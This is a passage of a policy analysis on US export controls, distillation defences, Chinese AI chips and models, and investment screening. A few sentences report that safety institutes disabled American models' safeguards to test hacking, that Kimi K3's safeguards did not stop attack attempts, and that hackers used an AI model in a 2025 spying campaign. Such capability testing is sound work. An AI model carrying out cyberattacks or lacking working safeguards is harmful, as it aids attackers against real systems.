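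Anthropic has also given up what it calls meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. A company that doesn't block copiers keeps them as paying customers, so competition alone may not produce good defences. Companies that want to cooperate worry that sharing information about customers could break antitrust or privacy law, and CNAS wants the government to clarify what they may share.

In July Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft". CNAS proposes that the president declare a national emergency over unauthorised distillation, which would let the government forbid American companies to serve named foreign firms. The government would target the resellers first, and impose full financial sanctions on the Chinese developers only if they didn't stop. Just Security has published a similar plan for gradually increasing pressure under existing laws.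 Sanctions on a developer like Moonshot could also hurt the many American programmers who use Chinese open-weight models, and Jensen Huang says American companies should "absolutely" use such models.

A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April 2026, but it was still a proposal when CNAS wrote in June. An emergency order would not need a vote in Congress.

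## How far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

Chinese developers can partly make up for missing chips by smuggling them, renting them abroad and copying American models. The effect of the controls is the shortfall that remains, and its size depends on what one measures. China is badly short of AI chips and probably will be until at least 2030, but its best models are only about three to eight months behind the best American ones on most measures. Its armed forces may have lost little so far, because many military uses of AI need few chips.

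### China's supply of chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Its newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that, counting both the number of chips and their speed, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI puts the totals at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

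At the end of 2025 China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, smuggled chips included. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates imply a world total of about 22 million, so China's share was

1.9 ÷ 22 ≈ 9%

ChinaTalk's larger count, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, would put China's share of the world's supply at about 13%. Huawei's production for 2026 equals nearly half of what China had at the start of the year, so China's supply is growing fast. But Nvidia alone will add about as much as the whole world had then, so China's share will probably fall.

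Meanwhile, Chinese chips are taking over the home market. In June, Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that Huawei and a smaller designer, Cambricon, were gaining ground in AI servers as Nvidia retreated. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to reach that share. But a large market share doesn't mean that buyers get all the chips they want. At its annual conference in September, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

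Memory is the main thing holding Huawei back. Epoch AI worked out where the memory for this year's chips probably comes from:

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to that in phones, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM from a stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and the smaller XMC |
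| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about a sixth of the chips have Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 control took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it this year. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025, in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, forecast that CXMT would make enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI's figure a year later is close to that forecast.

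The slower memory limits what half of Huawei's chips can do well. A chip has to reread the model's active weights from memory for each token it writes. If those weights take up 50 gigabytes, the 950PR, which reads 1.6 terabytes a second, can write at most 32 tokens a second for one user, while the 950DT, which reads 4 terabytes a second, can write at most 80. Reading a user's question needs less memory traffic for the same amount of arithmetic, so Huawei sells the 950PR for that work.

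CXMT, which former Samsung employees helped to build, plans to make far more HBM. SemiAnalysis expects the number of wafers it starts for HBM each month to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Nvidia's chips will improve in the meantime. Epoch AI compares how much usable HBM each company would have if Huawei used only Chinese memory, and how much computing each gets from a gigabyte of it. Multiplying Nvidia's two advantages gives

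2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

By 2028, Huawei would make only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach about 11%.

These forecasts depend on many guesses about factories that don't exist yet, and Huawei looks worse when measured by raw arithmetic speed than by some other measures. Its output using Chinese-made memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028 if measured by memory speed, which matters a lot for running models. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them, and plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year. But distant chips in these systems have to share connections, so how well the systems work will depend heavily on the software and the task.

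Decisions in Washington and Beijing could change China's supply of advanced chips faster than Huawei can. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the new American licensing policy could shrink the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If 600,000 H200s really are waiting in Hong Kong, Beijing could immediately let in the equivalent of about two thirds of Huawei's production for the year.

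### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines

Huawei increasingly relies on SMIC, China's leading foundry, to make its processors. Many of the processors in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, but SMIC is expected to make most of those in the 950. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print very fine patterns with DUV light.

A lithography machine can print lines only so close together. The smallest distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next is roughly

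2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k depends on the process and is about 0.28 at the practical limit. The best DUV machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can therefore print lines about

2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 80 nanometres

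apart. Yet the finest wires in SMIC's newest process, called N+3, are 32.5 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found this when they took apart a Huawei phone chip.

SMIC achieves the finer spacing it needs by processing one layer several times. For the thin silicon fins that form the transistors, it seems to print temporary lines 128 nanometres apart. It coats them with a film, etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines, and then removes the lines. Each line leaves two thin walls, so the spacing falls to 64 nanometres. Repeating the process on the walls reduces it to 32 nanometres. Further exposures cut the resulting stripes into separate pieces. Less crowded layers need their spacing halved only once.

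With these methods, SMIC's N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. Every extra pass needs more masks (the stencils that carry the pattern) and more steps, and each pattern must line up almost perfectly with the last. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in cost or maturity.

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work. A standard approximation shows why it matters so much for AI chips, which are very large:

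yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × area in square centimetres)

Huawei's 910C used pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres. If there were 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, only 26% of them would work. The 950 uses pieces of about 400 square millimetres, of which 45% would work at the same defect rate, so a wafer would yield about 70% more working silicon. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the pieces smaller.

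Huawei's phone chips give the clearest before-and-after comparison of the controls' effect. In 2020 Huawei and Apple were among the first customers for TSMC's N5 process, but the foreign direct product rule ended Huawei's access late that year. The phone chip Huawei was selling at the end of 2025 has a lower transistor density than N5 offered five years earlier. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than that core and draws only one watt. Without the controls, Huawei would presumably have moved on to TSMC's newer processes, as Apple did.

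But SMIC has kept advancing. It was shipping its first 7-nanometre chips in mid-2022, before the October rules, and N+3 is its third generation. Ahmad and Wagner think the next one could match N5, at higher cost and with less room for error. They also report that the Chinese government has made SMIC license its processes to another foundry group, Hua Hong. The Entity List restricts companies by name, so it becomes less useful once several of them know how to run the same processes.

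All of this still depends on ASML's DUV machines. In July 2026, Potkin reported for Reuters, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai, had begun mass-producing an immersion machine. The news site The Information reported that the company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. "Mass production" overstates that scale, since China imported about 45 DUV machines a year between 2021 and 2024.

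Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan said a factory needs machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Accuracy matters even more for a foundry like SMIC, which has to line up many passes. The Chinese machines will therefore probably be more useful for older kinds of chip at first. They also give Beijing some protection in case Congress passes the MATCH Act and ASML's sales and servicing stop. That protection is incomplete if the machines still need German lenses, as China's flagship DUV machine reportedly does. The EUV prototype in Shenzhen is years from production.

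### How far behind the models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best public American models on 3 December. He counted from 1 September, when Claude Fable 5.1 became the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

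A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and would have been 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi that day on another index from the same testing firm, Artificial Analysis. Someone could therefore have reported in October that China had nearly caught up and in December that it was three months behind, even though the Chinese model had not changed.

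Several other groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects comparisons on different skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* includes DeepSeek's own estimate for V4. *How far behind are open models?* separates publicly downloadable tests from private ones.

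| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | about 8 |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4, general ability | 3–6 |
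| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on nine public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models on eight private tests | 8–10 |

Most of these sources compare open models with closed ones, which works as a comparison between China and America only because the best open models are now Chinese. The measured gap also depends on the test. A developer can train for a public test, deliberately or because the questions have ended up in its training data. Private tests are harder to prepare for, and the gap on them is almost twice as long, which suggests that the smallest estimates understate it somewhat.

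The pattern for hacking is less clear. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. But CAISI found a shorter gap in hacking, with GLM-5.2 matching an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. UK AISI reports that the hacking gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed.

An average can also understate the gap in the skills that matter most. On Raschka's index, the earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights were released. UK AISI and CAISI's joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found a much larger gap. In one part, the models had to write working attacks using 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%,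 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

In the simulated company network described earlier, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The gap may be smaller for a real attacker, because the institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. On the other hand, the network had no defenders, who might have caught K3 early. The test of V8 flaws is also a single benchmark, and Moonshot has since released a better model.

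None of these scores depends on how many copies of a model its owner can run, so much of the effect of a chip shortage would not appear in the table. The gap may also be larger than it looks if American companies have better models they haven't released.

### Why a small gap doesn't settle the argument

Suppose that a model's quality depended only on computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demands of large AI models double every 6 to 10 months. America has about eight times as much computing power as China. Eight is three doublings, so Chinese models should be between

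3 × 6 = 18 and 3 × 10 = 30 months

behind. Even the longest estimate in the table is 10. The calculation is crude, because no country puts all its chips into one model, and a company with fewer customers can use more of its chips for training. Still, Chinese developers are much closer than their share of the world's chips would suggest.

Critics of the controls can take this as proof that they failed, because chips turned out to matter less than Washington thought. Supporters can say that the controls worked, and that distillation and smuggling made up most of the loss. Or the gap might have closed anyway, because researchers publish their methods and followers avoid the leaders' mistakes. The measured gap is the same in all three cases. What the debate needs is

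effect of the controls = gap today − gap there would have been without them

and only the gap today can be measured. If it is five months, and China would have been five months behind anyway, the controls achieved nothing. If China would have drawn level, they gained five months, and if it would have been three months ahead, they gained eight.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, nearly three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi. Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford, so a lack of chips can't be the only reason companies fall behind. This is evidence against export controls explaining the whole Chinese gap, though Amazon may not have tried as hard as Moonshot.

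DeepSeek trained V3, the model that convinced many people the controls had failed, on H800s that were legal to buy under the 2022 rule. Its success shows that the first limits were too loose, but it is weak evidence about the tighter ones of 2023 and after. Because chips last for years, a ban on new ones also takes time to have an effect.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying what would have happened without the controls. It compares Chinese and American developers before and after major American policy decisions, including the export controls. One measure is how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub made their own copies of projects related to language models. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American developers, a difference of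 about one copy per project every eight weeks. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently.

This fits the critics' claim that Chinese developers learned to manage with less because of the controls. But the study measures interest and activity rather than the quality of the models. Jin and colleagues describe an association, not an effect, and the study can't rule out other causes. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, which would have drawn developers to language models everywhere, and perhaps especially in China.

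Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Developers' actions also suggest a shortage. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to buggy, poorly documented software, and predicts that Chinese developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training while they can get them.

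The controls have very probably slowed Chinese developers to some degree, because a company that can't get the better chips it wants must spend time and money on substitutes. Any estimate of the delay in months is still a guess. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the long-term contest between open and closed models "more of an economics question" than one of ability. A company with too few chips to serve many customers earns less and has less to spend on its next model. If economics does matter more, a chip shortage may do more harm over several years than it has done so far.

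The coming year will be a better test because several of the substitutes are becoming harder to use at the same time. Huawei will have used up its foreign memory, the November rule restricts renting, and American companies have begun to block distillation. If Chinese models still keep pace, it will be hard to argue that any of these substitutes mattered much, but if the models fall behind, it will be hard to tell which loss was responsible.

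### Whether the armed forces are short of chips

The controls are also meant to slow China's military use of AI, but the evidence is thinnest on whether they have. Nobody seems to have published how many AI chips the Chinese armed forces use, or what they can't do for lack of them, so researchers can only estimate how many they would need.

Anyone may download Kimi K3. If the Ascend 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each, as Epoch AI assumes, four servers of eight could run one copy. A thousand such copies would need

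1,000 × 32 = 32,000 chips

That is about 2% of Huawei's production for 2026, or a tenth of the 950DTs. A thousand copies could translate intercepted messages, summarise reports or look for weaknesses in software on a large scale. The government can also give the armed forces priority, so a national shortage would affect civilian companies first. Allen's reason for a ban on the whole country was that Chinese military buyers are hard to tell from civilian ones, but such a ban may not hurt both equally.

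Ahmad and Wagner point out that Chinese chips can matter strategically without matching TSMC's if they are good enough for running models and for security-sensitive work. Drones and missiles mostly use small chips made with older processes, which the AI chip rules don't cover.

Chip limits could matter more for work that needs a lot of computing power. Weapons designers, for example, use supercomputers for simulations. An army that wanted to analyse video from thousands of drones at once, or to run tens of thousands of hacking agents, might need a large part of the national chip supply. Training a leading model from scratch also takes a lot of computing power, but the armed forces can use models that civilian companies have already trained. That leaves them some months behind, as those companies are, which is a short delay compared with the years armed forces usually take to adopt new equipment.

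A lag of a few months could matter in cyberattacks, because a model that can take over a browser is useful at once. K3 couldn't do this in the institutes' test, while the best American models often could. But Chinese hackers can also use American models. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign used Anthropic's, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that its other tools were unsophisticated and mostly open-source. The model ran on chips that Anthropic managed, so no limit on China's chip purchases would have stopped the campaign.

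## What rules on investment add

An investor can get a company's technology by buying the company, without exporting or stealing anything. In April 2024 HieFo, a new firm controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought a chip factory in California along with its designs. The engineers and machines stayed where they were. Export controls don't cover a change of owner, so the United States has a separate law for such deals.

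A foreign investor who buys a whole company decides who works on its designs and who gets its products. A smaller stake may still come with a right to see technical documents or a seat on the board, where directors discuss unreleased products.

American investment in China transfers technology less directly than Chinese investment in America. An American fund that backs a Chinese start-up often provides help as well as money. The US Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the rule behind the current American programme, lists prestige, help with management, introductions to investors and skilled staff, access to markets and easier access to further finance.

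Large companies can bring more to China than an investment fund can. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) notes that American firms have opened research centres and factories in China and formed joint ventures there. Chinese policies also require foreign firms that want to sell in the country to produce locally and transfer technology to Chinese companies. An American firm needs an export licence to share controlled technology with a Chinese partner, but a lot of useful knowledge about running a factory or a laboratory isn't controlled.

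### Foreign money in American firms

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury secretary, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. If it has serious concerns, it can recommend that the president block a deal or undo one that has already closed.

Before 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) could review a deal only if it gave a foreigner control of an American business. That year Congress passed a reform, together with the new export control law, that extended reviews to smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology. CFIUS can now review even a 5% stake in such a company, but only if it gives the investor a seat on the board or a right to observe its meetings, access to technical information that isn't public, or a say in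 decisions about the technology. If sending the technology to the investor would require an export licence, the parties usually have to notify CFIUS before they close the deal. For most other deals, notification is voluntary.

HieFo's purchase of Emcore's chip business shows how this works. Emcore is an American company that makes navigation equipment for aircraft and weapons. Its chip business used indium phosphide, which produces and detects light well, so it is used in the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Genzao Zhang, Emcore's vice president of engineering, co-founded HieFo. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Trump Orders Divestment in $2.9M Chips Deal* puts the price at $2.92 million, including about $1 million of liabilities, and says that largely the same team would keep running the technology in Alhambra, California.

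Treasury has a team that looks for unreported deals in news stories, tips and intelligence reports. HieFo filed with CFIUS only after that team had investigated, according to US Treasury's *Statement on the President’s Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. CFIUS then identified two risks. HieFo's owner could gain access to Emcore's designs and know-how, and HieFo could send its indium phosphide chips abroad instead of to American customers.

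On 2 January 2026, twenty months after the sale, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up the business within 180 days and to destroy or hand over every copy of the designs. Arnold & Porter's *Executive Order Requires Chinese-Controlled Firm’s Divestment of EMCORE Corporation’s Digital Chips Business* (2026) adds that HieFo must report its progress every week and let officials inspect its premises and computers. The deadline was 1 July unless the committee extended it, and neither HieFo nor the government seems to have announced a sale.

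The government could act against HieFo's purchase without proving that the company had done anything wrong. The White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation* cites only "credible evidence" that HieFo "might take action" that threatens national security. This is an advantage over criminal law, which could be applied to Linwei Ding only after he had copied Google's files. A purchase also produces contracts that officials can find.

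But the order can't recover everything. Zhang had been in charge of engineering at Emcore, so he already knew much of what the committee wanted to protect. And if HieFo had wanted to copy documents to China, it had twenty months to do it. The government can still get back the factory, its output and whatever the engineers invent there next.

Screening also puts investors off before they make an offer. Chinese venture investment in American start-ups reached a record $3 billion in 2018 as investors hurried to finish deals before the reform, then nearly stopped, according to The Star's *Chinese tech investors fleeing Silicon Valley* (2019). But the retreat wasn't permanent. S&P Global (2026), whose wider count includes private equity and Hong Kong investors, puts investment at $26.11 billion in 2021, a boom year for start-ups everywhere. By 2025 that had fallen to $5.96 billion, and the number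 of deals from 438 to 164. A lawyer at Clifford Chance blamed tighter screening, especially of deals involving technology or data. These totals include many businesses with no sensitive technology, so they don't measure how much know-how the United States kept because Chinese investors pulled back.

### American money in Chinese firms

In 2018 Congress also considered regulating American investment abroad, but dropped most of the proposal after companies objected. President Biden revived it with an executive order in August 2023, and the Outbound Investment Security Program took effect on 2 January 2025. It covers investment in Chinese companies (including those in Hong Kong and Macau) that work on chips, quantum technology or AI. The rules ban some kinds of investment and require investors to report others. Unlike CFIUS, the Treasury doesn't review these deals one by one, so investors have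 to work out for themselves which rule applies.

In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law as part of the annual defence bill, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The programme had depended on an executive order that any president could revoke, and it now has a legal basis for seven years. The law extends it to several other countries, including Russia and Iran, and to supercomputing and hypersonic weapons. On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed the detailed rules, which go a good deal further than the current ones:

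| Chinese company's work | Current rule | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban or report, depending on the model's purpose and training | Ban for any AI system |
| Advanced chips, design software and some chipmaking tools | Ban | Ban, with additions including high-bandwidth memory and DUV inputs |
| Other chips | Report | Report, including testing and assembly |
| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban for a wide range of work |

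WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) calls the AI proposal "significantly more restrictive". The current rule bans investment in a company that develops a model for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or one that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Above 10²³, investors only have to report the deal. A common estimate of the operations in training is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, times the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about

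6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is only a third of the threshold for the ban. So an American could lawfully invest today in a company developing another V3, if the model had no military or surveillance purpose and the investor notified the Treasury. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the Treasury now wants to drop the thresholds because the technology is changing too fast to define advanced models by any single number. Its new definition of AI would cover almost anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

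Both versions exempt many investments that provide only money. Americans may buy shares on a stock exchange, and under the current rule they may put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as passive investors. The proposal would also exempt deals of $50,000 or less, according to Wiseman and Tang (2026), in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Under the proposal, a pension fund could buy $500 million of shares in a listed Chinese AI company without telling the Treasury, while a $60,000 stake in a start-up would be illegal. This distinction makes sense only if the main danger is the help that investors give along with their money.

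The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026) describes the first penalty, which the Treasury imposed in July 2026 and announced in October. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The investment was legal, but Amidi hadn't reported it, and the Treasury imposed a fine of more than twice the amount invested.

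Even an investment of $92,478 may be worth pursuing, because Amidi is also the parent of Plug and Play, a Silicon Valley business that introduces start-ups to investors and large customers. Those introductions could be worth far more than $92,478 to a young robotics firm. Whether Noematrix got any is not public. The October proposal would make the investment illegal outright.

Investors and start-ups have also found gaps in the current definitions. Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved its legal home to Singapore, and the American venture firm Benchmark invested in it. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the deal. The proposal would count a company as Chinese if its main business activities are in China or if a Chinese person can direct its management, wherever it is registered. That should cover a company like Manus if most of its engineers are still in China, but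 perhaps not if they have moved too. The definition would be harder to apply to a company like Megaspeed, whose owner on paper was Singaporean, because officials would first have to find out who really controlled it.

The Treasury took comments on the proposal until 7 December, and the law requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The current rules apply until then. The law firm Wiley notes in *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026) that the new rules won't be retroactive.

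Europe and Japan have concentrated on inbound investment. Under a 2019 European Union regulation, governments share information about foreign purchases, but each decides for itself whether to block a deal. Since 2020 Japan has generally required foreign investors to notify it before buying 1% or more of a listed company in a sensitive industry, down from 10%. On outbound investment, the European Commission asked member states in January 2025 to review what their companies were putting into chips, AI and quantum technology abroad, but it didn't propose a ban. Japan had no programme like the American one. A Chinese start-up that has to turn down an American fund may therefore still be able to find a European or Japanese one. Rhodium Group expects Washington to use its trade deals to press its partners for similar rules.

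### Whether China needs American money

Most American venture money had left China well before the outbound programme began. American venture investment in Chinese start-ups fell from $17.4 billion in 2018 to less than $4 billion in 2019, according to figures from Rhodium Group and a partner organisation reported by Park of the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy. The report attributed the fall to a cooler market for Chinese technology as well as the trade war. S&P Global (2024) found that deals had fallen for a second year in a row and listed the planned restrictions among several causes.

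By the first quarter of 2025, American investors accounted for less than 2% of the $6.9 billion that went into Chinese technology start-ups, according to China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025). That is at most

0.02 × $6.9 billion ≈ $140 million

compared with an average of about $4.4 billion a quarter in 2018. The two figures come from different counts, and neither separates AI and chips from other technology, but a thirtyfold difference is too large to be an artefact. The programme was only three months old at the end of that quarter. Fear of the coming rules may have kept some investors away after 2023, but it can't explain the collapse of 2019. So the programme has probably stopped fairly little investment up to now, and it will matter more if Chinese AI companies become attractive enough to bring Americans back. Benchmark's investment in Manus suggests that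 some were already interested.

Critics of the rules argue that the Chinese government can replace any money the Americans withhold. It spends heavily on chips, and China Innovation Watch reports that 82% of start-up funding in that quarter went to manufacturing, especially semiconductors. The replacement looks less complete for AI start-ups. Total investment in Chinese AI companies fell from $23.3 billion in 2021 to $7.8 billion in 2023, then recovered modestly, according to Crowdfund Insider's *China’s AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors* (2026), which summarises research by the data company PitchBook. Young companies were hit hardest, with early-stage deals falling from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026).

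The state did not make up the whole shortfall through these deals, since the totals still fell by a lot. But venture investment fell in most countries after 2021, and a count of deals leaves out subsidies, bank loans and the research budgets of large companies like Alibaba. It also seems unlikely that Chinese AI was severely short of money, since its best models were within months of the best American ones during the same period.

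Supporters of the rules reply that the aim was to cut off the help that comes with American money. When the Treasury proposed the first version in 2024, its assistant secretary Paul Rosen said that the rule was about the benefits American investors provide "beyond just capital", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *Treasury Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Restrict US Outbound Investment* (2024). A state fund can supply money, but it may not know which American engineer is looking for a job or how to win customers in Europe. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the rules for a different reason. He told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can".

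Rosen's argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Treasury's rule lists the benefits but doesn't quantify them. A proper test would compare Chinese start-ups that had American backers with similar ones that didn't, and even that could mislead, because good investors choose companies that were likely to succeed anyway. Contacts and experience also remain after the American owner leaves. In 2023 Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, announced that it would split off its Chinese branch. The branch became a separate firm called HongShan, and its staff still know how to build a technology company.

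Venture investors typically know about hiring, sales and raising money, but rarely know how to tune an etching machine or polish a mirror for EUV light. CXMT needed Samsung's engineers for that kind of knowledge, and no fund could have supplied it. A joint venture or research centre could supply it, because experienced engineers work beside local staff there every day. The outbound rules cover joint ventures and research centres as well as venture deals, and covering them is easier to defend than banning small stakes in start-ups.

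## Whether combined measures work better, and what they cost

Investment rules, export licensing and server security each block a different way of getting the same technology, so how well one works depends on which other ways remain open. Supporters of the combined approach conclude that the United States should use all three. But each added rule also burdens companies, allies and scientists, often ones it isn't aimed at.

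### Buying, copying and building

Suppose a Chinese company wants an AI model as capable as today's best American one. It can buy advanced chips and train the model itself, copy an American model by theft or distillation, or wait until Chinese factories can build enough good chips. If it takes whichever route is fastest, then

time to get the capability = shortest of (buying, copying, building)

The times in this table, in years, are invented figures:

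| Policy | Buying | Copying | Building | Fastest | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5 | none |
| Chip controls only | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.75 | 3 months |
| Protection against copying only | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | none |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 18 months |

In this example, chip controls make buying chips six times slower but delay the company by only three months, because it copies instead. Protection against copying causes no delay on its own, because the company can buy the chips. Together, the two measures delay the company by eighteen months, fifteen more than chip controls alone.

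In the model, copying is the fastest route once both measures are in place, at two years, so chip controls strict enough to make buying take ten years would add no delay. Critics claim that controls speed up China's own chip industry, but a shorter building time would make no difference unless it fell from four years to below two. If it fell to one year, the total gain would shrink from eighteen months to six.

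The weak point is that copying also takes chips. Suppose the nine months of copying consist of three months to collect the weights or answers and six months of work on the company's chips. If controls halve the number of chips it has, the work takes twelve months and copying takes fifteen. Chip controls alone would then gain nine months, not three. If controls leave the company with a tenth of the chips, copying takes more than five years, and buying becomes the fastest route at three years. Guarding the models would then add no delay, which is McGuire's view of distillation taken to its limit.

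The most realistic case depends on what the copier wants. Even very strict controls would hardly slow an intelligence agency that needs only a few copies of a stolen model. Training a new leading model, however, takes thousands of chips, even for a developer that starts with copied answers.

Companies can also use several routes at once. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for developing Kimi K3. Anthropic says that Moonshot, K3's developer, was collecting Claude's answers in the same months. If rented chips and copied answers go into the same model, losing either one slows the developer, so each measure has some effect alone and the extra benefit of combining them is smaller than in the table.

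### Chinese developers under both kinds of pressure

In the autumn of 2026 the United States made two of these routes harder to use. American developers reported better defences against distillation in October and November, and the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story from 26 November, describes the effect on Moonshot and Zhipu and is the best direct evidence so far on the two measures together.

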